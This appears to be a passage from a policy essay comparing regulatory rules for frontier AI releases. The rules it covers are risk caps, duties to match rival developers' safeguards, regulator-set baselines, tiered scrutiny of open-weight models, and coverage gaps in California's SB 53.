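A cap limits the total risk instead of the risk each developer adds. Suppose a regulator sets the cap at 1.2%. A builds safeguards, but its model still brings the total to exactly 1.2%, which leaves no room for anyone else. B and C then have to wait until A improves its safeguards or something else lowers the risk. As with the Clean Air Act's increments, an earlier applicant can use up the room that careful latecomers need.

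The regulator could instead divide the allowance equally in advance. If the developers' additions to risk can be summed, three developers would get about 0.067 points each. A model that adds 0.5 points without safeguards would then need safeguards that remove 87% of the added risk, compared with 60% if its developer had the whole allowance. With six developers, the figure would be 93%. Existing developers would have a good reason to keep newcomers out, because each new developer would mean the others needed stronger safeguards.

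A cap works worst after someone has broken it. If A has published unguarded weights, the total is already 1.5%, and refusing C's guarded model won't bring it down. A regulator could let C release its model if C offsets the risk it adds, for instance by paying for better screening of DNA orders. Tse and colleagues provide some support for counting such measures, because in their framework the same model can be above or below the risk threshold depending on how well society can withstand the harm. But the regulator would have to measure both the added risk and the offset, and overestimating the offset would be as dangerous as underestimating the risk.

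### A duty to be safer than the rival

A law could turn OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a careless rival into a duty for every developer. Its effect would depend on which rival was used for comparison. If B were compared with A, the law would require almost nothing of B. If B were compared with C, and C's safeguards removed 70% of the added risk, B would have to pay for safeguards at least that good and wait until they were ready.

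The Frontier Model Forum suggests a milder version, in which developers commit to standards "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information to make this possible. If the baseline is the standard of the least careful developer, B has no obligation. If it is common practice, B has some obligation, but the standard can still fall when several companies relax their practices together.

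The EU Code guards against this in developers' methods. It defines "best practice" by what the providers of advanced models accept, which could slip if they all became careless. But the Code also requires a state-of-the-art framework, and according to METR's quotation, it defines the state of the art as something that "goes beyond best practice". So a signatory can't defend poor tests by showing that its rivals' are just as poor. The requirement doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable once a model has been tested well.

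A duty to match the safest rival would let a rich company force smaller ones to copy a very expensive safeguard by adopting it. Anthropic's voluntary promise to match better safeguards avoids this problem by covering only those Anthropic can copy at similar or lower cost. A law could include the same limit.

### An outside body that moves the baseline

Under this rule, B would have to persuade a regulator that A's release had changed the baseline, and keep its safeguards until the regulator agreed. B would want to show that A's model is dangerous and badly guarded, while A would want to show the opposite. The regulator would hear from both and could inspect A's model, so it should judge better than B could from outside.

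A regulator that agrees with B would also do better to order A to add safeguards or withdraw the model than to excuse B. It would need to move the baseline only if such an order would not work, either because A had published the weights or operated in another country.

The EU's AI Office already has some of the information needed for this. Signatories normally give it access to their unredacted model reports, so it could compare A's safeguards with B's. They must also tell it about material changes in the risk landscape.

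*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) assesses a US blueprint under which frontier models would have to pass an assessment run by CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards. This requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with every frontier release, and staffing may be the main constraint. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. It also wants liability for severe harms, without a blanket exemption, so that breaching the other duties has consequences.

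The rule that applies while a regulator is deciding could matter more than how fast it decides. If B must keep its safeguards until the agency rules, a shortage of staff keeps them in place longer, but if B may drop them unless the agency objects in time, the same shortage makes it more likely that B can drop them.

### Less scrutiny behind the frontier

Tse and colleagues' framework combines absolute limits with a rolling rule that sets how much scrutiny an open-weight model gets. If A's model is more capable than the best closed models, A pays for an outside audit and waits for it. B and C, which arrive after closed models have caught up, can use standard tests.

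Release depends on a separate system of zones. A model in the green zone can be released in full, one in the yellow zone needs a restricted or staged release, and one in the red zone stays unreleased pending re-evaluation. Tse and colleagues describe how the model GLM-5.3 went first to vetted security partners and then to a wider group of users, with the full weights published only after safety evaluations. Following A therefore reduces the testing B has to do but doesn't permit B to cross a red line.

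The two systems can conflict. For example, a red line might sit at a capability score of 100 when the closed frontier has reached 150. A new open model that scores 110 would get simplified evaluation because it is well behind the frontier, even though it is over the red line and needs a thorough one. The faster closed models advance, the more often this will happen. Requiring full testing at a fixed score below each red line would solve the problem.

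Tse and colleagues partly address this problem by advising developers to periodically review whether cumulative trends have shifted the appropriate threshold for release. They also set a lower capability threshold for open models than for closed ones, because an attacker can remove an open model's safeguards. This makes the framework stricter than a simple comparison with the frontier, provided the lighter tests can detect a model that has crossed the lower threshold.

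### Developers outside the rules

All six rules are weaker if D doesn't have to follow them. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only those with over $500 million in yearly revenue need a framework. A small company that retrains A's published weights with little computing power of its own probably falls outside the law, even if it removes every safeguard. California's legislators wrote that smaller companies, or those behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that this might require additional legislation. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

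The federal draft that preceded FRONTIER also had a gap, since it covered only frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue. Raising such limits spares small companies requirements they may struggle to meet, but under a rolling baseline it also allows more developers to lower the standard for everyone else. Gaps in coverage do less harm under a fixed baseline, because D's release doesn't change what careful companies have to prove.

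The rules also differ in how much they require developers to know about one another. A fixed baseline requires B to understand only its own model and the world without AI, while a duty to be safer than a rival requires it to know that rival's safeguards in detail. SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and barring them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. B can therefore trust A's published claims more than before, though A may redact trade secrets and security details.

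Openness can make models less safe. If B announces that it has lowered its safeguards because A's model is dangerous and unguarded, it also tells attackers which model to use. OpenAI's clause has this drawback because it requires a public acknowledgement. Companies could share such information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, or a regulator could receive it in confidence and publish only the decision. In that case, the public would have to trust the regulator's account of why B no longer needed its safeguards.
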